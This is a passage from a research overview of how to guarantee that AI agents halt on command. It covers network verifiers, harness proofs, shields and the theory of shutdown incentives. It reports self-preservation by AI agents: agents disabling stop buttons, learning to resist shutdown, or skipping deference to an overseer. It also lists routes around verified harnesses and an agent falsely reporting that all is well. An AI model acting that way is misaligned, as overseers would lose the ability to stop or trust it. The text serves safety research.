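If all three terms are 0, then y = 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. To negate a variable x, the network computes 1 − x. Extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1. The results for n clauses add up to exactly n if all the clauses are true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

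So no verifier is likely to be fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, turned into networks in much this way. Alpha-beta-CROWN and three other tools solved all 100. NP-completeness is also a milder obstacle than that of Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. A complete verifier will eventually settle any claim about one pass through a ReLU network, though it may take too long to be practical.

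Developers can make their own network easier to verify by keeping it small, giving it few inputs, or training it in ways that tighten its bounds. A network whose only job is to decide whether to halt could be tiny.

### From a proof to a deployed agent

A proof usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In the worked network, halting wins by at least 0.6 for x from 0 to 1, so rounding makes no difference. If the region ended just short of 1.6, the margin would be tiny, and using a different processor or adding the same numbers in another order could reverse the result. A specification can guard against this by requiring halt to win by a stated margin.

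Verifiers also round their calculations. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. Some newer tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding in their bounds, at least when they run on an ordinary processor. In earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 they stopped letting such near misses count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

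Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. In 2026, the organisers marked at least one answer as wrong for eight of the 13 tools. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong answers, and alpha-beta-CROWN had one. These counts overstate the danger somewhat because they include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less harmful than false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN's error came in a benchmark built to catch unsound tools, where some properties have counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

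Without test cases that have known counterexamples, a false proof can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

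Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, which is impressive but not reason enough to take its proofs on trust. A counterexample is easy to check independently, but most proofs that no counterexample exists are just a tool's report that it has finished searching. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

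The proof holds only inside the chosen region, where x is from 0 to 1 and the flag is 1. It doesn't cover a sensor reading of 1.8, where the example network ignores the command, or a weaker flag. If preprocessing delivered the flag as 0.6, the halt score would be 0.96, and the network would carry on whenever x was 0.96 or more. A developer therefore has to show that the agent's inputs stay inside the region, or have the harness stop the agent when they don't. For very small controllers, a verifier may cover every possible state. One VNN-COMP benchmark requires this for control systems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 of its problems.

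Even a proof over the right region usually concerns one decision, while an agent makes many. The worked specification applies only when the flag is already on, so it doesn't stop an agent from spending the previous ten steps disconnecting the button. The flag would then never come on, and the proof would still be valid. Similarly, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that networks give the right advisories in particular situations, but not that an aircraft following the advisories avoids a collision.

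Proving a property over many steps requires a model of how each action changes the world. One approach is to prove that a set of safe states is invariant, meaning that the agent's action in any of those states leads to a state in the set. An agent that starts in the set then never leaves it. For halting, the set could contain the states in which the stop button works and the observation lies within the verified region. Researchers have proved such properties for small controllers of systems with known physics. There is no comparable model of the surroundings of an agent with access to email and the internet, and a proof would be only as good as the model it relied on.

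### Language models and stop commands

For a language-model agent, the region of inputs that count as being told to stop is hard to define because it isn't a range of numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages. Some of these mean "stop", in any language and with any spelling mistakes, and no simple boundary separates them from "don't stop until you're done". The same words may be an order from the user or a line in an email that the agent is reading. Most of the problem is defining the region precisely, since someone would have to write down what people mean.

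One way around this is to verify a small classifier and define its region by example. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP used this approach. Their sentences came from two datasets, one about people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot and one about medical questions. Each sentence was reworded in several ways, and a language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The region was the smallest box around all versions of a sentence, and the classifier had to give every point in the box the same label. A developer could do the same with stop commands for a classifier in the harness.

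Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the property for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the rest, even though the researchers had trained the classifiers to withstand such changes. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, so the classifiers could be better than this suggests. But the proofs may guarantee less than they seem to, because a new way of saying "stop" could fall outside the box. They also depend on an unverified language model to produce the 30 numbers they start from.

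Current tools can't verify the large model directly. Alpha-beta-CROWN often failed to prove or disprove properties of vision transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, even though their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Language models have billions of parameters. In the NASA presentation *AI Verification Tools*, Agogino says that many systems are too complex to verify formally. NASA's AdaStress tool instead learns which situations are most likely to cause a failure and tests those. This can reveal that an agent fails to stop, but can't prove that it always stops.

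Software running a language model usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same stop command may work one time and fail the next. The relevant measure is therefore the probability that the model complies. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's output meets a stated requirement.

The method starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of compliance and explores the possible outputs as a tree, one token at a time. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model must make no further tool calls after a stop command. For the first token, the model gives "Stopping" a probability of 90%, the start of a tool call 4%, and everything else 6%. The tool call breaks the requirement whatever follows, so the upper bound falls to 96%. The method then expands the most probable unfinished output, "Stopping",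 and finds that the model ends its reply there 95% of the time. That adds 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% to the lower bound. The probability of compliance now lies between 85.5% and 96%, and further steps will narrow the range.

The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops, which makes them stronger than an estimate from repeated trials. For comparison, *BEAVER* includes a simpler method that samples complete outputs and adds or subtracts the exact probability of each new one. But all of these bounds apply to a single prompt, so they don't cover a prompt that says "halt" instead of "stop", or a context with one more email. To make a claim about stop commands in general, a developer would have to compute bounds for a representative sample of prompts, and the guarantee would be distributional. Two of the VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method with the same limitation. It handles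 large networks better than their exact methods do, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Using interpretability to shorten proofs

Verifiers generally treat a network as arithmetic, without using information about what its parts do. Knowing what the parts do can make a proof much shorter. In the worked example, once someone notices that the two ReLUs combine to give x, the proof is a single comparison between 1 and 1.6.

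Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a short list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but with 64 possible numbers and four places there are nearly 17 million lists, and the total grows 64-fold with each extra place. If a researcher finds that the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can check the attention and the copying separately and combine the results, which takes far fewer steps.

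*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of a model into a program that takes the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Because the program still checks the weights, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues found that they could therefore use the tightness of the bound to test how faithful their interpretation was. This test is more demanding than ablating a feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes, because the explanation has to account for the model's accuracy on every input that the bound covers.

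So far the method has worked only on toy problems. The transformers had one layer and lacked standard components of a language model, and Gross and colleagues couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. The main obstacle was "structureless errors", their term for the small, patternless effects that any explanation of a network leaves out. In practice these effects probably mostly cancel out, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all reduce accuracy. As they build up through the network, the guaranteed accuracy can fall until the guarantee is useless. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists follow-up papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

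Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases. That would work well for many purposes, but less well for shutdown, because an emergency that requires stopping an agent is unlikely to be a typical case. Even a strict proof that a model is 99% accurate would allow it to ignore one stop command in every hundred. A developer who wants a universal guarantee for a language-model agent today therefore has to prove something about the software around the model, and assume that the model might do anything.

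## Verifying the software around the model

The harness that carries out a language model's tool calls is ordinary software, and engineers have been proving properties of ordinary software for decades. They can therefore try to prove that the harness will do nothing more after a shutdown command, whatever the model writes. Such a proof is useful only if someone has stated exactly what "stop" requires and the agent can act only through the harness.

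### Stating the requirement

In everyday language, "stop" leaves open whether an agent may finish what it has started. Linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements about sequences of steps, forces a developer to decide. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that an agent never takes a certain action three times in a row. A strict rule about stopping would be:

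G(stop → X G ¬effect)

G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", the arrow means "implies", and ¬ means "not". An effect is anything that changes the world outside the harness, such as sending a payment. The whole formula means that whenever a stop command arrives, the harness produces no effects from the next step onwards. The X gives the harness one step to react. The second G makes the ban permanent, so a developer who wants the option of restarting the agent would instead use a ban that lasts until an authorised person lifts it.

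This rule doesn't require the agent to halt. That needs another formula, in which F means "now or at some later step":

G(stop → F halted)

A harness can satisfy either formula and break the other. If it blocks every action but keeps running the model indefinitely, it has no effects but never halts. If it sends a thousand queued emails and then exits, it halts but breaks the first formula. A log with a single payment after the command shows a violation of the first formula, but no log can show a violation of the second, because the agent might still halt later. Operators would normally want a deadline, such as halting within five steps, though this doesn't limit the time in seconds because one step can last as long as the slowest tool call.

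Both formulas are trivially true if "stop" never becomes true. This would happen if the harness treated every stop command as conversation, as OpenClaw's did with Summer Yue's "do not do that".

### A payment queue

Model checking automatically tests such a formula against a design. A program explores every state the system can reach and looks for a run that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample.

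One example is a harness that makes payments through a queue. It tracks whether the stop flag is on and whether a payment is waiting. When the model requests a payment, the harness adds it to the queue unless the flag is on. A stop command turns the flag on permanently. A separate part of the harness, the worker, sends whatever is in the queue. To keep the example small, the queue holds at most one payment and only one thing happens per step.

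| State | Stop flag | Queue | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Empty | A request leads to state 2, a stop command to state 4 |
| 2 | Off | Payment waiting | Sending the payment leads to state 1, a stop command to state 3 |
| 3 | On | Payment waiting | Sending the payment leads to state 4 |
| 4 | On | Empty | Nothing |

The model checker finds a run through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in which the model requests a payment, the stop command arrives and the worker sends the payment anyway. The harness refuses new requests after a stop command, but it checks the flag only when a request comes in, not when the payment goes out.

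The fix makes the worker check the flag at the moment of release, so in state 3 it now discards the payment. The harness can then send a payment only from state 2, where the flag is off. Once the flag is on, nothing turns it off, so no payment can follow a stop command in a run of any length. The checker had to examine only four states to establish this.

The worker must check the flag and release the payment in a single indivisible step. If it checks in one step and sends the payment in the next, a stop command can arrive in between. One way to prevent this is a lock that makes the harness finish any payment in progress before it registers the command.

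The repair also assumes that the harness can block every payment. Suppose the agent has already launched a background program that can make payments itself. The checker will find a counterexample immediately if the developer includes this program in the model, but will report that the formula holds if the developer forgets it. A payment that a bank has already accepted for tomorrow causes the same problem, because the harness can no longer block it.

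Real harnesses have far more than four states. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so 20 of them give about a million. Developers usually cope by leaving out details that shouldn't affect the result, which adds to the risk of leaving out one that does.

### Checking an agent's decisions

Researchers were model checking autonomous agents well before language models could act as agents. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, worked with colleagues on systems in which a small rule-based program, which they call a rational agent, makes the high-level decisions. The agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so a model checker can examine both which action the agent chooses and why.

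Fisher's group had the checker try every combination of information the agent might receive. For an unmanned aircraft, they proved that whenever the agent believed something was approaching head-on, it also believed it was steering right, as aviation rules require. A failed attempt to prove that a satellite would return to its path revealed several bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to go to two places at once.

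These proofs concern what the agent tries to do, given its beliefs. They don't require a model of the physical world, but they don't show that the agent's beliefs are true. A rational agent could be proven to try to halt whenever it believes someone has told it to, and still carry on because the message never arrived.

The approach needs a small agent. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, Fisher explains that high-level rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but the proof methods don't scale so well. A language model has no list of rules to check, so the approach doesn't apply to it directly.

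### Shields

Shielding adds a verified component that can overrule the learned agent without changing it. Alshiekh and colleagues developed the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A developer writes the requirement in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then finds the states from which the shield can prevent a violation, whatever the environment does. When the agent chooses an action that would lead outside those states, the shield replaces it with a safe one.

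The shield needs no information about how the agent learned or makes decisions. It also works during training, when a learning agent is most likely to try something dangerous. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which extends shields to requirements with real-time deadlines, distinguishes two designs. A post-shield corrects the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of all the safe actions to choose from.

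Because a shield looks ahead, the strict stop formula can make it block actions before anyone sends a stop command. Suppose an agent can schedule a bank transfer that goes out two steps later and can't be cancelled. If a stop command arrived in between, the shield couldn't prevent the transfer, so it has to block the agent from scheduling any such transfer. The developer could avoid this by counting the scheduling, rather than the transfer, as the effect, but then money may leave the account after a stop command.

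Delayed signals cause a similar difficulty. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano, 2025) extends shields to handle late observations. But if a stop command takes two steps to arrive, a shield cannot detect that someone has just sent one. To guarantee that no effect follows the sending, it would have to block everything all the time. A useful shield can guarantee only that no effects will follow the command's arrival.

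For a physical machine, "no effects" may not even be the right requirement. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider a car that must not hit an obstacle ahead. If v is its speed, B its braking power and d the largest disturbance that could work against the brakes, the car can always stop in time while its distance from the obstacle is greater than:

v² / (2(B − d))

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared and a disturbance of 1, needs just under 29 metres to stop. A verified monitor lets the learning agent accelerate only if the car could still stop afterwards. The strict stop formula would forbid braking, because braking is also an effect, so a car that obeyed it would keep rolling.

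Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds as long as their equations describe the car accurately, and a second monitor continually checks that they do. If the monitor finds a mismatch, the agent may take any action and is rewarded for returning to conditions the equations describe. This makes sense for an agent that has to keep driving through a situation nobody modelled, but an email agent's harness should presumably stop everything instead.

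### Temporal rules for language-model agents

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, applies temporal logic to language-model agents. It treats the model as a component that might do anything and checks the events around it. It includes 23 rule templates, one of which forbids deleting something and then sending an email. In tests on 15 synthetic scenarios, it judged recorded runs with about 87% accuracy, while verifying the language model's outputs directly was only 13% accurate.

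Checking a recording can show that one run broke a rule, but it proves nothing about the next run. One of the templates requires a person to confirm any critical action within the next k steps. If "critical action" means the action itself rather than a request for it, an agent could satisfy this template by deleting Yue's mail first and getting her confirmation afterwards.

### Containment verification

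Moon and Varshney go further and prove their properties for every possible run. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write requirements alongside the code, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets them.

In Moon and Varshney's proof, the AI model is a procedure with no body, which they call a "havoc oracle". The proof assumes only that the procedure returns an action of one of the permitted types, so Dafny has to prove each requirement for every action the procedure could return. The proof therefore applies whether the model is helpful, confused or trying to defeat the harness.

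The proof then compares two state machines, an abstract one that sets out what the harness may do and a concrete one that describes how it operates. It has three parts:

1. The two machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching step, and they end up in matching states again.
3. If the abstract step obeys the safety policy, so does the concrete one.

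Induction shows that every run of the concrete machine has a matching abstract run, and a separate proof shows that all abstract runs obey the policy. This kind of argument is called refinement. The harness rejects any forbidden request from the model, and in the proof this counts as an event with no effect.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph of steps, and the model's choices determine which step comes next. They proved that the harness reads files only within a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and never exceeds a maximum number of steps. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and when they tested the Python version with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

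Claude models wrote most of the formal material. This created a risk that the specification would just describe what the code does, so the model that wrote the safety property couldn't see the code. Each specification also had to pass automatic checks. For example, verification had to fail when another model inserted a plausible mistake into the proof.

The evaluation covered only two agents, each verified with and without the restriction on seeing the code. All the proofs succeeded, and Dafny needed at most 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. But one specification passed every check while leaving the agent's document retrieval unmonitored. The template had no place to record retrieval, so a model that could see the agent's code left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls. Moon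 and Varshney report this failure and propose also checking that each property applies to something that can happen.

Even a good proof relies on components it doesn't cover, known as its trusted base. Here it includes Dafny, the safety policy, the correspondence between modelled events and real ones, and the code that turns the AI model's text into an action. The proof also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The method's main attraction is that the trusted base doesn't include the AI model, its training or its prompts.

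### Adding a stop command to the proof

None of the properties that Moon and Varshney verified involves a shutdown command. The closest is the step limit, which ends a run whether or not anyone has asked it to stop. If the limit is 100 steps and the user says stop after 10, the harness can take 90 more without breaking any verified property.

Their theorem could accommodate a stop rule, though. It covers any policy that relates the state before a step (s), the model's action, the resulting event (e) and the state afterwards (s′). A developer would add a stop flag to the state, specify that an arriving command turns it on, and add this to the policy:

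If s.stopped, then e = no effect and s′.stopped.

If a command arrives in one step, the flag is on at the start of the next. Whenever the flag is on, the policy forbids effects in that step and keeps the flag on for the next, so effects are forbidden for the rest of the run. This is the strict stop formula, where "stop" means that the harness has registered the command.

The command would have to be a second arbitrary input, separate from the model's action, so that Dafny's proof covers its arrival at any step and the model can't withdraw it. The developer should also prove that a command can arrive while an action is waiting. Otherwise the new rule might be true only because that case never arises, as with the rule about the empty list.

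Timing is harder to verify. In a real harness, a stop command often arrives while the program is waiting for the model or a tool. Moon and Varshney's state machine leaves out concurrency and timing, so it can't represent a command that arrives between checking the flag and sending a payment. A convincing proof would have to model that gap or rely on a verified lock.

To prove that the agent also halts, the developer would need to show that the loop exits once the flag is on, and that every call to the model or a tool eventually returns or times out. The existing step limit can't replace a timeout, because if a call hangs in step 10, the agent never reaches step 100.

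### Guaranteed safe AI

A harness proof can guarantee that no payment leaves after a stop command, but proving that the world is then safe would require a description of the world. Researchers in a broader programme are trying to supply one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as an upper bound on the chance of harm.

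The world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. For the payment queue, it might include the bank's own queue and cancellation rules, and the verifier could then establish whether a stop command also prevents tomorrow's transfer. But if the bank changed those rules, the proof would no longer apply to the real situation.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that strong guarantees of this kind are possible in the near term. His main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where harm happens. NASA's engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

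He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data, and a team at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain.

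In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, where the function of much of our RNA is still unknown. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to such tools couldn't compete with those building general AI.

A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than most proponents make. Nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser won't produce certain listed pathogens, or that a chip obeys a remote kill switch. Steve Omohundro, whose work with the physicist Max Tegmark was one of Dickson's targets, answered that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He also expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe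 AI*, Tegmark describes an early step that he acknowledges is a toy example. An automated tool turned what a neural network had learned about addition into Python code, and researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly.

Both sides have a point, and for shutdown they are partly discussing different guarantees. Dickson's objection mostly doesn't affect a proof that a harness won't release a payment after a stop command, because that proof is about software. His own example shows that such proofs are already practical. The objection is much stronger against a claim that nobody will be harmed after an agent stops. Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't help there if the description of the world were wrong.

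Some researchers hope that agents can learn the world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should build a symbolic model of its environment as it learns, so that a verifier can analyse the model and detect when it no longer fits. The proposal is still mostly a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or plans can lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model is updated.

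### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has moved towards verifying software. ARIA, a British government research funder, is spending £59 million on the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

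The programme cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. His successor, Nora Ammann, gave a second reason in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

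ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is starting with cybersecurity. According to its funding page, teams can apply at any time to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

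This is a retreat from the original goal, but it could help with shutdown more directly. A verified operating system or firewall would close some of the routes around the harness, so effect exclusivity would be less of an assumption. The programme also aims to help people review specifications, because Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on them as AI writes more of the proofs. Those reviewers would need to catch cases like Moon and Varshney's empty list.

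### Bypasses and permitted harm

A containment proof covers every action that passes through the verified interface, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. Even a model that has worked out exactly how the harness operates can't get a forbidden action through it. But the proof doesn't cover effects that bypass the interface, for example through the operating system. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade and could give a program greater privileges than it should have.

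A broad interface can undermine the guarantee even if the software has no bugs. If the agent may run any command, the proof rules out very little. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces. An email agent, for example, might have one tool to suggest a deletion and another to carry out a deletion the user has approved. A narrow interface makes the agent less versatile, which many users will dislike.

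The guarantee also doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions. An agent can pay an approved supplier the wrong amount or email a lie to an approved address. The stop rule doesn't restrict either action until the stop command arrives, and someone has to decide to send it. If the agent is allowed to message its operator, it can falsely report that everything is going well, and a harness that meets its specification will still deliver the message.

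## Removing the incentive to resist shutdown

A verified harness can restrain an agent that works to keep itself running. Some theorists would rather design an agent that has no reason to resist shutdown, and they have proved several theorems about when this is possible. The theorems describe idealised agents, and each depends on assumptions about what the agent knows, how it learns or what it prefers. Whether real agents meet those assumptions is mostly an open question. In one test, language models behaved only partly as the theory predicts.

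### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an agent will let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know the value to her of an action it is considering. It can act without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

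Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The table shows the results for different levels of robot confidence and human error.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Wait |
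|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 30% | 8.5 | 0 | 6.35 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because it learns something about the action's value from her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

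In the last row, the human blocks 30% of good actions and allows 30% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 6.65 − 0.3 = 6.35 and the robot does better by acting. At this level of confidence, the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than about 9.5% of the time. At the original confidence of 0.6, it keeps deferring up to an error rate of about 43%.

Sometimes a robot should override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, who shouldn't have access to an off switch. But the 0.95 is the robot's own estimate, and an overconfident robot will ignore people when it most needs correction. If the true probability is 0.6, a robot that acts at once loses 2 on average, while waiting for even the error-prone human would have gained 1.8.

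The theorem also assumes that delay does no harm. In the third row, waiting gains only 1 over acting, so the robot would do better to act if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 1. More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that the robot already has the human's interests as its goal. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that this seems to require solving the whole problem of aligning AI with what people want.

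Thorstad also cites pushback from Sven Neth's 2025 paper *Off-switching not guaranteed*. The theorem closely resembles a standard result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. It therefore gives an agent no reason to defer if the agent doesn't value information in this way, or doubts that the human's choice reveals what she wants.

### Several agents with one overseer

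Agents that would each defer on their own may not do so together. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, first work out exactly when a single agent defers. They assume that its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. A number β measures how unreliable she is. The agent waits if and only if:

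|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent that gets to know its user well has a smaller σ², so it defers over a narrower range.

Their main example has two agents, each running one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's −0.48, with σ² and β both set to 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the result is the weighted average of their values.

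If the other campaign were certain not to run, each agent would wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. But if the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, since the manager might then run only the campaign the first agent thinks is bad. The second agent reasons the same way, so both launch without asking.

The agents start close to the limit of 0.5, but they fail mainly because much less is uncertain once the second campaign is running. Launching the first then moves only 40% of the budget. By the formula, the first agent would then launch whenever it valued its own campaign above 0.2 and the other equally far below zero.

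Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that would each defer alone also defer as a group, however many there are. But even a small departure from this can break the result. If running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 would defer alone but not alongside a campaign that was already running.

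A manager who never made mistakes would also remove the problem, because waiting would then always be at least as good as acting. The model leaves out communication between agents, which might help them agree to wait or help them mislead each other.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid its operator because interruptions reduce its reward. Suppose a robot earns 7 points for working indoors and 10 for working outdoors, but half the time it goes outdoors, the operator stops it and it earns nothing. If the robot learns from its average result, it values going outdoors at 5 points and stays inside, although the operator never meant to discourage outdoor work. If it could disable its off switch, it would have a reason to learn to do that too.

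In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed "safe interruptibility", which means training agents with algorithms that don't learn from interruptions in this way. Q-learning is one such algorithm. It estimates the value of each action and moves the estimate towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The max term uses the value of the best action available in s′, even if the robot doesn't take it. When the operator stops the robot outdoors, Q-learning still counts the 10 points it could have earned there, so with no discounting it values going outdoors at 10. It needs enough uninterrupted runs to learn what outdoor work is worth. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action that followed, including a forced stop, so it values going outdoors at 5 unless someone modifies it.

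Policy-gradient methods don't have this protection. They make actions more likely when the whole run earned a high reward, so if an interruption lowers the reward, the actions that led to it become less likely. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 test in a gridworld, a simple game played on a grid of squares. An agent trained with Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it.

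This is a serious limitation because developers usually use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models. Even with a suitable algorithm, the result guarantees only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. Thornley and colleagues point out that the agent might still resist shutdown in deployment if it generalises badly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly treats the handling of interruptions as a question about training. Once the agent is deployed, only the behaviour of the trained policy matters.

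### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which agents will interfere with a shutdown button. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose, for illustration, that these choices lead to a 50%, 10% and 90% chance of shutdown, and that the agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, trying to prevent the press 9.4, and trying to get the button pressed 4.6, so the agent would try to prevent the press. An agent with the values reversed would try to get the button pressed.

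Thornley's first theorem reaches this conclusion without assigning numbers to outcomes. It needs six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
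- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it values equally.
- It has no objection to manipulating the button as such.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but his second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack one. The second theorem assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it values 3 facts in a short run exactly as much as 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short outcome can therefore equal at most one long outcome in value, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of short and long outcomes.

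The third theorem shows that an agent willing to give up a little now for more later will, in some cases, also make a sacrifice now to influence the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This is a problem because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

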